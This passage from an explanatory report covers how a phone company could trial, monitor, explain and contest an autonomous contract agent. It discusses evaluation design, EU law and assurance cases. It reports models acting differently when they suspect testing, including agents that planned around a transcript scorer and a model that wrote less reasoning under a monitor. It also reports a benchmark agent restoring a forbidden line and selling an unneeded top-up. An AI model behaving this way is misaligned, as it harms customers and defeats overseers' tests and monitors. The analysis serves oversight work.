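The system still compared well with people. Earlier studies using the same standard found that ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% or 73% of cases on average. But eye doctors also look for other problems. The system was not designed to find glaucoma, and it did not flag six of the 11 people with a sign of possible glaucoma. Similarly, a clerk might notice someone trying to take over a customer's account, and a trial that scores only the choice of plan would not measure the loss of that check.

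"Autonomous" also has a narrow meaning here. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the system decides who should see a specialist but doesn't make a final diagnosis, and its manufacturer accepts liability. If it raises a false alarm, the patient goes to an unnecessary appointment.

### Whether performance replaced explanation

IDx-DR is partly interpretable because it has separate detectors for the kinds of damage that doctors look for, such as small bleeds, and another algorithm combines their results. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design should make the system more robust to small changes in an image and less prone to racial bias. In the trial, race and ethnicity had no significant effect on accuracy.

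Knowledge of the disease helped the developers build the system and gave them reasons to expect it to work, which performance evidence then supplemented. The trial did not measure whether anyone understood the system's results, and the clinic staff who acted on them relied on performance evidence and didn't need an explanation. Abràmoff and colleagues say the trial results led "in part" to the authorisation, so there may have been other grounds.

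The trial could be relied on that heavily because it had one fixed question with an agreed way of finding the right answer, and the system it tested did not change. A contract agent takes many different actions, and specialists may disagree about which plan is best, but the company can still copy much of the trial's design.

### Designing a trial for the contract agent

The company should start by deciding which tasks the agent will handle. The FDA, for example, authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The contract agent could handle requests for a cheaper plan from customers with one line and no overdue bills. Clerks would keep handling all other requests until the company has tested the agent on them. If the company wants to use the same explanations for those requests, it has to test the explanations on them too.

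It then has to define failure before seeing any results. For example, a change might count as a failure if the new plan would have cost the customer at least £5 more over the next three months than the plan a tariff specialist would have chosen. "The customer was unhappy" is too vague, and "the billing system rejected the change" misses most bad changes. More serious failures, such as changing the wrong person's contract, need their own definition and limit.

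In shadow mode, the agent receives real requests and drafts changes in a copy of the billing system, while clerks handle the same requests without seeing the drafts. The specialist reviews every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, since clerk and agent can make the same mistake. The company can also check whether the agent's explanations help an investigator find the cause of each failure. Shadow mode can't test how the agent deals with the consequences of its own actions, such as a customer calling back about her new plan.

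The agent should then get wider permissions in stages, starting with changes that are cheap to undo. These thresholds are invented:

| Type of change | Likely cost of a mistake | Failure-free drafts needed | Bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roaming alerts | An unwanted message | 300 | 1% |
| Monthly plans | A month's overcharge | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Two-year contracts | Hundreds of pounds | 30,000 | 0.01% |

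Drafts count only towards their own type of change, because success with roaming alerts is weak evidence that the agent can handle two-year contracts. When the agent first makes a type of change live, the company should limit it to a small share of customers and delay each change by a day so that those customers can cancel it.

### How many runs the trial needs

If every run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

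(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. An agent with a higher failure rate would get through all 300 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 runs without a failure. If the company makes 20,000 changes a month, a 1% failure rate means 200 bad changes a month, compared with two at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

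The test also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The company could allow one failure, but it would then need 473 runs for the same 1% bound, and it would have to choose that rule before testing. It also can't keep adjusting the agent and retesting until a version passes, because if ten versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them passes.

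Checking 30,000 drafts at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours. Trials on that scale are easier when an archive already contains the right answers. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) tested another eye-screening system on records of 101,710 patient visits. A phone company, however, is unlikely to have specialist judgments on that many old contract changes.

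### What can make the calculation wrong

Runs are often dependent. Suppose the company reaches 300 runs by testing 30 accounts ten times each. If the correlation ρ between runs on the same account is 0.5, a standard adjustment for groups of m runs gives the number of independent runs they are worth:

300 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The bound is then about 5% instead of 1%. Random trials can also miss a fault that affects only one type of account. If the agent mishandles every account with two lines, and these accounts make up 0.5% of requests, there is a 22% chance that 300 random requests include none of them. The company should test such groups separately.

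The specialist checking the runs may also miss failures. If the specialist detects only 80% of them, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate. If the specialist does no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, the bound is over 7%.

After an agent gets a new model or tool, its earlier runs are evidence about a different agent. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, which researchers ran at eight sites when the developers of IDx-DR paired an improved version with a handheld camera. A company with 1,000 suitable requests a month would need two and a half years to collect 30,000 runs, and the developer would probably replace the model before then. Replaying old requests on both versions can show where they differ, but agreement on those requests doesn't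 rule out new faults.

Rare, severe failures are a problem even when the average is accurate. A 1% chance of an £11 overcharge costs 11p per change on average, while a 1-in-10,000 chance of a £50,000 loss costs £5. A trial can include more of the dangerous cases. In the IDx-DR trial, over half of the people with disease (101 of 198) came from a deliberate effort to include more such people, and the researchers corrected the specificity estimate for this. But the company can't oversample a failure that nobody has thought of, so it must also limit how much damage any one action can do.

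The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. If the agent is careful only when it thinks it is being tested, the company learns almost nothing from 30,000 clean runs about how often the agent will fail with real customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned around a scorer they thought would read their transcripts, and Astra could write less reasoning when told of a monitor. These cases show that current models can respond to signs of evaluation, but not that customer-service agents do worse work when they think they are unobserved.

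Shadow mode helps because the requests are real, although the agent may notice that the billing system is a copy. An engineer could mix shadow and live records and ask another capable model to sort them. If that model does much better than chance, the agent can probably tell the difference too. The company should also compare failure rates before and after the agent goes live. No failures in 300 shadow drafts followed by six in 300 live changes would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03). The agent might have recognised the trial, or customers' requests might have changed.

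### When to withdraw permission

While clerks approved every change, their rejections showed the company when the agent was getting worse. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* says that removing the clinician from autonomous eye tests increases throughput "at the cost of any continual feedback signal". The company has to pay for a replacement for the clerks' feedback, such as a specialist's review of 300 randomly chosen live changes each month.

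Suppose the company tolerates a 1% failure rate for some type of change and withdraws permission if the specialist finds eight or more failures in a month. If the true rate were 1%, this would happen by chance in about one month in a hundred. If the rate rose to 3%, the rule would trigger within a month about 68% of the time and within two months about 90% of the time. A single change to the wrong person's contract should stop the agent immediately, and so should a new model version the company hasn't tested.

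Withdrawing an agent only works if people can take over its tasks. A company that has dismissed its clerks will be tempted to explain away the eighth failure, so companies should keep enough trained staff to handle the requests by hand.

### The argument that performance is enough

If an agent passes all of these trials, it is hard to see why anyone should also demand an explanation of its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Explanations can also do harm, as in the experiments where they made people and AI judges more willing to accept wrong answers. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, stating in its full title that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while "black-box interaction" is both necessary and sufficient.

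The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk is the best argument for reading a model as well as testing it. Testing it on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern. A prospective trial might have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients at risk. Reading the model exposed it before anyone acted on the predictions.

An explanation can also make a single failure much more informative. One bad change in 3,000 barely changes the failure rate, but if an investigator finds that the agent looked up the wrong line, the company can check every account with two lines the same afternoon. The customer whose contract was wrong also can't learn from a low failure rate why it happened to her, which is part of why Sanchez and Yu insist on contestability.

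For roaming alerts, the performance argument seems right. Mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, and the company can collect thousands of runs, so it could reasonably skip the explanations and keep only the logs. For two-year contracts, it may never collect 30,000 independent runs on one version of the agent. Faithful explanations could help it find faults that didn't appear in the trial, but they can't replace the missing runs. Until it has enough runs, a person should keep approving these contracts.

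## Giving affected people a way to contest what an agent did

An agent that passes its trials will still make some mistakes. The phone company's customers could once ask the clerk to reconsider, but the clerk is gone, so a customer who has lost a contract or a refund needs someone else to ask for a review.

### What it means to contest a decision

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) defines contestability as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge an algorithm's decisions. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan take a broader view in *Shaping Our Tools*. They write about professionals, such as lawyers who use software to sort evidence, and argue that making systems transparent or explainable isn't enough. A system that learns its rules from data can be hard to inspect, and it may treat the same person differently at different times. Kluttz and colleagues want designs that let professionals question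 a system's results as they work, and rules that keep them doing so.

At the phone company, that professional was the clerk. Without the clerk, the customer is best placed to question a decision. She knows more about her own life than the clerk did, but much less about tariffs, and she has never seen the agent's instructions.

Sanchez and Yu also draw on a paper by Kenneth Bamberger, Deirdre Mulligan and Victor Zhenyi Wang, which claims that people must be able to challenge a system while its developers are designing and configuring it, as well as after it has made a decision. Sanchez and Yu describe this need as demonstrated, but the paper is a manuscript due out in 2027, and a claim about what systems ought to offer is difficult to demonstrate.

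People affected by an agent's decisions need a way to contest its instructions as well as the individual decisions. Suppose a phone company's agent is told to choose the longer contract when two plans suit a customer equally well. A customer who complains may get out of her two-year contract, but the next customer will get one too. To challenge the instruction, someone has to know it exists and be able to reach the person who can change it. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) warn that value choices like this one get hidden in technical detail, where the public can't examine them. They want affected people to take part throughout a system's development, and designers to keep such choices easy to change. The phone company could, for example, show the agent's instructions to a panel of customers before launch. Mulligan and Bamberger rely on legal and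 policy examples, which don't show how many bad decisions such a panel would prevent.

### When the law requires an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to let a machine alone make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

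The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like the phone company's. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information showing that her credit was very good.

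The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. In the terms used for testing explanations, it has to be faithful. It also has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The phone company therefore couldn't meet this duty by sending a customer the log of the agent's run. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone like CK how far different data would have changed the result.

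Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

Other duties apply under different conditions:

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
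| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A machine alone makes a decision with significant effects | An explanation and, in most cases, human review on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A company bases such a decision on certain high-risk AI systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system is in use | People who can oversee, override and stop it |
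| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The main reasons |

The US duty applies whether a person or a program refused the credit. The AI Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but an agent that only chooses tariffs probably falls outside that category. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation under Article 86 depends on the same definition of high-risk, so people are unlikely to get much use from it before then.

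If a clerk really made the decisions, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions might not have applied, and the company takes on those duties when it replaces her with an agent. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires that somebody can still step in. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a supervisor with the knowledge and authority to stop the agent might be enough.

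Keeping a clerk who approves everything would be a risky way for a company to avoid the rules on automated decisions. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer. That case concerned a score passed from one company to another, but a court could reason the same way about a clerk who almost never disagrees with the agent.

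### True explanations that don't help

An explanation can meet a legal duty without helping the person who receives it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the US. The family's assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B generates the explanation that the assets are too high, which is true. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will still be refused because of the home.

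Arunkumar V calls the missing quality recourse validity. Let x be the application, D the rules that decide it, and Δ the facts the explanation cites, leaving out what the person is asking for. The explanation is recourse-valid if

D(y) = allow, for some application y that differs from x only in Δ

Here Δ contains only the assets. Every application that differs only in assets still includes the home, so the explanation fails. If it cited both facts, it would pass. When several reasons are each enough on their own for a refusal, a valid explanation has to cite at least one fact from each.

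Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, covering access to computer systems as well as food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when two or more reasons applied, fixing just one of them almost never led to acceptance. The models received the rules and the application and had to explain the refusal in a few sentences. These are the average shares of explanations that were recourse-valid:

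| Separate reasons for refusal | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Ordinary checks don't catch these failures. Knowing whether an explanation gave a true reason predicted whether it was recourse-valid no better than a coin toss. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct or nearly so. When Arunkumar V asked them instead whether changing exactly the facts named would lead to acceptance, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the weakest scored 0.67. A company that uses a critic agent to check its refusal letters should therefore ask the agent whether changing the facts named in a letter would lead to acceptance, and test its answers against the rules.

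Recourse validity is also a generous measure, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even a change it doesn't suggest. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, 37% to 95% of their explanations were recourse-valid, depending on the model, but following the advice exactly as written worked only 8% to 56% of the time.

The study involved no real applicants. It used artificial applications in which every combination of facts was equally likely, so it doesn't show how often real applicants face several reasons at once. A language model identified the facts cited in each explanation, although its verdicts agreed with a human's on 95% of a sample of 200. An explanation can also pass by listing every fact that a person could change, whether or not it mattered, so Arunkumar V separately measures how many of the cited facts were relevant.

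The finding matters for US credit refusals because official guidance advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If five separate reasons apply, a lender could follow that guidance and leave out one that will block the next application.

A company whose refusals come from fixed rules can largely avoid the problem. A program can work out every reason for a refusal and pass the list to the model that writes the letter. For three small models, this raised recourse validity to an average of 95%. The method doesn't work for an agent that uses its own judgement, because nobody has a complete list of its reasons. The company would have to make the suggested change in a copy of the request and run the agent on it several times to see whether it now accepts.

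In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts the applicant couldn't reasonably change, such as citizenship. Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models' explanations would make this clear to applicants. Even a valid explanation shows an applicant only how to satisfy the rules. If the facts are wrong or the rules are unfair, the applicant needs a way to dispute them.

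### A refused contract, from notice to correction

Suppose the phone company also operates in the EU, where its agent refuses a customer a €10 monthly contract. The company's rules exclude anyone with an unpaid bill or a credit score below 600. Its records show an unpaid bill of €35 at the customer's address, and a credit agency has given her a score of 560. But the bill belongs to the previous tenant, and the company had reported it to the agency under the customer's name, which lowered her score.

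| Stage | What should happen | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The customer learns that an agent refused her, for which two reasons, and how to reach a person | The phone company |
| Explanation | The company explains its rules, and the agency explains how it arrived at 560 | Each company for its own part |
| Challenge | She sends her tenancy agreement, and somebody reviews the refusal | An employee with the power to reverse it |
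| Secrecy dispute | If the agency claims a trade secret, an outside body decides what she may see | The data protection authority or a court |
| Correction | The company removes the bill, the agency raises her score to 640, and the company accepts her | Both companies |
| Wider repair | The company looks for other customers with a previous tenant's bill | The manager responsible for the agent |

The company could wait for her to ask for its reasons, but including both her score and the bill in the notice saves time. If the notice mentioned only her score, she might spend months trying to raise it without finding out about the bill.

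The employee who reviews the challenge is more likely to catch a mistake than the clerk was. People who approve hundreds of routine requests miss most of the bad ones, but this employee knows that the customer disputes the decision, and she has new evidence to consider. She also needs the agent's records to see where the bill came from. If she can only repeat the agent's answer, the customer hasn't had a real review.

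CK's case shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the decision, and the company challenged the order in court. It lost in October 2019 but still gave her no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the court's order, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then went to a second court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her and referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after her first win. The dispute was over a contract worth €10 a month. Few customers would go that far, so the phone company shouldn't take a lack of appeals as a sign that its refusals are correct.

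Even if the bill is the customer's and the score is accurate, she may think it's unfair to deny somebody a phone over €35. Her data has no errors to correct, so the manager who set the rule has to answer her objection. The customer may also need other people's help, because she can't tell from her own refusal whether the cut-off of 600 mostly excludes young people or recent immigrants. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that the public needs ways to contest such decisions collectively when they don't serve its interests.

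### Whether an agent can do the contesting

Sanchez and Yu would extend transparency, interrogation and steering to machine orchestrators. When a refusal is wrong, an agent could probably use all three better than a person could.

An agent could read the record of every refusal, while the employee sees only those that customers challenge. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues similarly that AI could let courts and the public question the very large records of US government agencies at much lower cost. An agent could also test the decision by rerunning the application without the bill. Once one complaint revealed the mistake about previous tenants, it could find another 300 customers with the same problem and reverse their refusals that afternoon. This is a large advantage, because most of those customers would never have complained, and a system of individual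 appeals does nothing for them.

But the agent would be checking refusals against the company's own rules. If the rules exclude anyone with a score below 600 and the customer's score is 560, the agent will find no error. The cut-off reflects a judgement about how much the company's losses matter compared with other people's need for a phone. A language model could write a good argument for lowering it, but nobody would have to reply. The agent doesn't lose anything when the company refuses a customer, no applicant chose it to represent her, and the company can rewrite its instructions if the agent objects too often. The GDPR gives the person affected by a decision the right to contest it.

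The clerk couldn't change the cut-off either, so putting her back wouldn't solve this problem. She might have told her manager that the rule seemed harsh, but her job was to apply it. The customer needs a way to reach somebody who can change the rule, and an authority outside the company to turn to if that person refuses to listen.

An agent working for the customer could help her contest the decision. It could ask both companies for explanations, keep track of deadlines and notice that the credit agency's answer contradicts her score. She would authorize it to act for her, as a client authorizes a lawyer, and could withdraw that authority. An agent that the company appoints to argue on customers' behalf has a weaker claim to represent them, though it might still find mistakes.

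Caputo separates understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing who is responsible for it. AI can make the reasons easier to find, but it can be hard to tell who is responsible when a chain of agents made the decision. The customer might learn that a credit agent supplied the score, a contract agent applied the rule and a critic agent approved the result, and still not know who has to answer her. The company can prevent this by naming a person responsible for each rule.

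Sanchez and Yu may agree with much of this. They write that any algorithmic system operating in society has to be contestable, whether its explanations go to people or to automated auditors. Their proposal is most convincing as an addition to customers' own rights. It works for mistakes that an agent can check against a fixed standard, such as a bill in the wrong name, but not for disagreements about the standard.

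TRUST also has no tier that measures whether a challenge changes anything, but the company could test this. It could create 50 wrong refusals and 50 correct ones in test accounts, then have people pose as the customers and appeal all 100, without telling the staff who handle appeals which ones are tests. It would then record how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones the staff reversed, and how long each appeal took. Some testers should accept the facts and object only to the cut-off, to see whether their complaint reaches anyone who can change it.

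## Combining the evidence into a case for unattended operation

The phone company now has trial results, measurements of its explanations, a test of its critic agent, an audit of its logs and a test of its appeals process. These results concern different things, so the company can't average them into a single score. Safety engineers combine such evidence in an assurance case.

### Claim, argument, evidence and doubts

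An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that such an argument covers deployment only in a given context. Critical industries have relied on assurance cases for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

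The phone company's case could be much shorter. Its main claim might be that the agent can change monthly plans for customers with one line and no overdue bills without a person approving each change, and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes will leave a customer at least £5 worse off over three months.

The argument for unattended operation divides into four smaller claims: bad changes are rare, the agent can't make certain forbidden changes, somebody will notice if the agent gets worse, and customers can get mistakes reversed. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, 3,000 drafts without a failure support the claim that bad changes are rare.

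A defeater is a doubt that could undermine part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as 20 overcharges among the first 3,000 live changes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the claim might still be true. For example, if the agent could tell that the trial wasn't real, the 3,000 clean drafts no longer show how it will treat customers. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because the test results still look good.

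### What each check can observe

An assurance case can still go wrong if its authors use a check to support a claim that the check can't decide. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes a way to prevent this. The framework treats each requirement as a statement about a run and asks who has enough information to decide whether it is true. It distinguishes three viewpoints:

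- The assessor has the complete log after the run, and sometimes facts the agent never had, such as which fault a benchmark planted.
- The agent has only the text it has produced and received up to the moment it decides.
- The gate is a program between the agent and its tools. It has the agent's text and the proposed action, and can refuse the action before it happens.

Let q(z) be what a check observes of a run z, and let f(z) be the correct verdict on that run. A check that uses only q can be right about every run only if

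f(z) = f(z′) whenever q(z) = q(z′)

A check has to give the same verdict on two runs it cannot distinguish. If only one of those runs is acceptable, one of the verdicts is wrong.

Suppose the billing records of two customers both show contracts running until December, but one customer cancelled by letter last week and nobody has entered the cancellation. The log, the agent's text and the gate's input are the same for both customers, so checks that rely on them cannot enforce the rule "never restore a line whose contract has ended". They can only enforce the weaker rule "never restore a line whose records show an ended contract".

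The same result explains why the phone company's engineer had to change customers' postcodes and rerun the agent, because the logs alone couldn't show the postcodes' influence. Huang's logic covers only single runs, so it can't yet express this test or the stability check in TRUST, both of which compare several runs. Huang says an extension could add such comparisons.

### Whether an action still rests on valid reasons

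An agent can follow every written rule and still act against information it has read. In one telecom run that Huang describes, the agent read that a customer had used 8.7 of her 15 GB of data and told her that she hadn't reached her limit. It later read the same figure again, told her that she had plenty left, and then sold her another gigabyte for $2. This broke no rule, because the agent had checked her usage and the price first and the top-up was within the permitted size.

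Huang's test for this kind of mistake begins with a map of the reasons in the agent's text. The map records which reasons an action rests on, which reasons contradict each other, and which ones still stand after any corrections. An action is grounded if

- the map contains an argument for taking it; and
- that argument, and everything it rests on, still stands.

The top-up depends on the premise that the customer has run out of data. The two usage readings contradict that premise, so the top-up is not grounded. The test would also detect an agent that acted on a fact that somebody had already corrected.

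The map covers what the agent wrote and received, not what the model believes internally, so a grounded action can still have an unfaithful explanation. Another program also has to build the map, and the test can't check any reason that program misses.

The test would probably also pass the plan change that followed the lookup of the son's line, because nothing in the agent's text contradicts the low usage figure.

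### A restored line that the benchmark scored as a success

Huang's main example comes from a published run of a telecom agent on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. At steps 9 and 10, the agent looked up a suspended line and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. The customer paid an overdue bill. At step 28, the agent restored the line, although company policy forbids this once a contract has ended. At step 37, it handed the customer to a human. The run received full marks because the benchmark required only the handover.

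Huang writes the rule that the agent broke as

G ∀ℓ ( e(ℓ) ⇒ G ¬Exec(resume(ℓ)) )

Here ℓ is a line, e(ℓ) means that the agent has received a record showing that the line's contract has ended, Exec(resume(ℓ)) means that the agent restores the line, and G means "at every point from here on". The formula means that once the agent has received such a record, it must never restore that line.

A program that applies this rule to the complete log catches the mistake at step 28, but by then the line is working again. To prevent the mistake, a gate needs a version of the rule that doesn't depend on later events. Under that version, the gate refuses to restore a line if any earlier record shows that the line's contract has ended. The two versions are equivalent for completed runs.

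The rule applied in 32 of the published runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of them. The benchmark passed 22 of those 30. When Huang replayed the 30 restorations through a gate, it blocked all of them, as expected, because it applied the same rule that had identified them. More importantly, the gate guarantees that future restorations will follow the rule, provided that every restoration has to go through it, the history is complete, and nothing changes between the check and the action.

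Huang did not let the agent continue after a refusal, so the replay doesn't show what it would have done next. It might have handed the customer over, or told her that the line was working. A gate can also block a forbidden restoration but can't make an agent act, so it can't enforce a rule such as "run a diagnostic after every repair".

### Adding checks to 456 runs

Huang applied several checks to 456 telecom runs, four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the comparison between checks is more useful than the failure rates, which are weak evidence about current agents.

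| Check | Runs it flagged | Total after adding it | Runs only it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Written rules, applied to the log | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support for the agent's claims and top-ups | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Early-warning monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The support check was a simplified version of the test for grounded actions. It accepted a claim that a fault was fixed only if the claim followed a healthy diagnostic result, and a top-up only if it followed a reading that showed no data left. The monitor was a program trained on other runs to predict which runs would fail. In one failed run of 107 steps, it gave a warning at step 4. The gate added nothing to the total because the written rules had already flagged all 30 restorations.

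The order of the rows affects the totals. The support check added ten runs when Huang introduced it, but the monitor also flagged five of those. Without the written rules, the other three checks would have flagged only 312 runs between them.

### Why a flag is not always a failure

The total of 407 is not a count of confirmed failures. Huang left out one formatting rule, which forbids the agent from writing text and calling a tool in the same message, because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs and including it would have flagged almost every run.

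The agent also may not have known that some of the remaining rules applied. Four of them, which account for 307 of the 540 rule violations, depend on which fault the benchmark planted, and the assessor knew this but the agent did not. Some violations also matter much less to a customer than others. For example, not checking the phone's status bar is less serious than restoring a forbidden line.

An unsupported claim can also be true. If, without checking, the agent tells a customer that her phone is working, it may be right. The phone company should still object, because the agent was right only by luck, but it shouldn't record a failed repair.

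The six runs that only the monitor flagged are probably the weakest part of the total. The monitor was trained to predict failure on the benchmark, and all six runs passed, so by that standard the flags were false alarms.

### Shared labels and silent runs

The monitor and the benchmark flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with about 93 expected if they had flagged runs independently. Huang trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, so the overlap shows that the monitor learned to reproduce those verdicts but doesn't confirm them. An assurance case that treats the two as separate evidence would count the benchmark twice.

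The monitor also inherited the benchmark's failure to flag forbidden restorations and detected none of the 30. When Huang trained it on violations of that rule instead, it detected 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were for runs without that violation. If the phone company trained a monitor on its critic agent's verdicts, the monitor would inherit the critic's failures in the same way, so the two would not be separate evidence.

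The other 49 runs passed the benchmark, broke none of the nineteen rules, made no claim or top-up that the support check rejected, and raised no alarm. They could still contain failures that the checks don't cover. Suppose a second agent sends the contract agent a customer's usage figures for only her three quietest months, and the contract agent chooses a small plan. Each figure is correct, the contract agent breaks no rule, and the figures it received support its choice. None of Huang's checks would flag this run, because nobody has written a requirement about what the second agent may leave out.

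To learn more about the 49 runs, the company would need someone independent to read them. A tariff specialist could do this in about a day, at ten minutes per run. If she found a new kind of mistake, the company could write a rule against it and apply that rule to all 456 runs.

### Evidence of different strengths

Huang matches each requirement with the kind of result that would satisfy it. An exact result holds for every run under stated assumptions. A suite result means that a named set of runs exercised the rule and none broke it. A risk result puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation, with a stated confidence, for a stated population of runs.

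The ledger then classifies each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Seven of the twenty telecom rules were established, but only for the 456 recorded runs. The other thirteen were addressed but not established because the agent broke each of them at least once. The overall risk of breaking the policy was unaddressed because no check put an upper limit on it. Even the rule with the strongest evidence, which applied in all 456 runs and was never broken, could have a true violation rate of up to 2.6%, because the runs cover only 114 separate tasks.

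A good outcome score can't fill such a gap. Let F be a failure on the benchmark, V a rule violation, and B a violation in a run that the benchmark passes. Then

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B)

In Huang's data, 160 runs (35% of the total) broke a rule but passed the benchmark, and these runs make up B. A developer could reduce F to zero without reducing B. The phone company defined failure in its trial as an overcharge of at least £5. A switch that saved a customer money would therefore count as a success even if she never agreed to it, so the company needs a separate limit on changes made without consent.

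It can add the two limits if they concern the same agent and the same customers. If it has 95% confidence that each kind of failure occurs in at most 0.1% of changes, it can be at least 90% confident that no more than 0.2% of changes have either kind. The calculation doesn't assume that the two kinds of failure are independent.

Huang requires an argument for why evidence about one deployment should count for another. A deployment includes the model, instructions, policies, tools, permissions and environment. Dropping the clerks' approval changed the agent's permissions, so the old test with clerks can't support the phone company's claim without such an argument. Adding a gate also changes the deployment, and the agent may behave differently after a refusal, so the company should install the gate before it runs the 3,000 drafts.

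These distinctions seem sound, but the experiment is a limited test of the framework. Huang co-wrote the work behind most of the specialised methods the framework organises, and used simple stand-ins for several of them. The twenty rules are one interpretation of one company's policy. A language model, rather than a person, audited the support check. The framework does not measure whether an explanation is faithful, so a company has to add that evidence itself.

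### A ledger for the contract agent

Here is how the phone company might fill in its ledger for monthly plans. The results and thresholds are invented.

| Evidence | Strength | Residual | Finding that withdraws permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 3,000 drafts without a failure | Failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | Failures the specialist missed; different behaviour outside a trial | Signs that the agent recognised the trial |
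| Written rules, applied to every log | Exact for logged events | Rules nobody wrote; facts missing from the records | A change to the wrong person's contract |
| Gate on forbidden changes | Exact if every change goes through it | Duties to act; records that are out of date | A forbidden change in the billing system |
| Test for grounded actions | A count of actions that rest on contradicted facts | Wrong facts that nothing contradicts | Repeated changes against the agent's own readings |
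| Changed and planted causes | Share of tested causes that the explanations mention | Causes nobody thought to test | An unmentioned postcode effect |
| Critic agent's qualification test | Rejection rates on held-out cases | Mistakes it shares with the contract agent | A rate below the pass mark after an update |
| Search of the log for 100 changes | At most about 3% of changes missing, if it finds all 100 | Entries that were false from the start | A log that contradicts the billing system |
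| Specialist's monthly review of 300 changes | Detects a large deterioration | Rare failures; new faults between reviews | Three or more failures in a month |
| Test appeals | Share of wrong decisions that staff reverse | Customers who never complain | Testers who can't reach anyone able to reverse a decision |

At a true failure rate of 0.1%, three or more failures in 300 changes would happen in about 0.4% of months, so the company would seldom stop a good agent by accident. The contract agent also loses permission after an untested update, because the update creates a new deployment.

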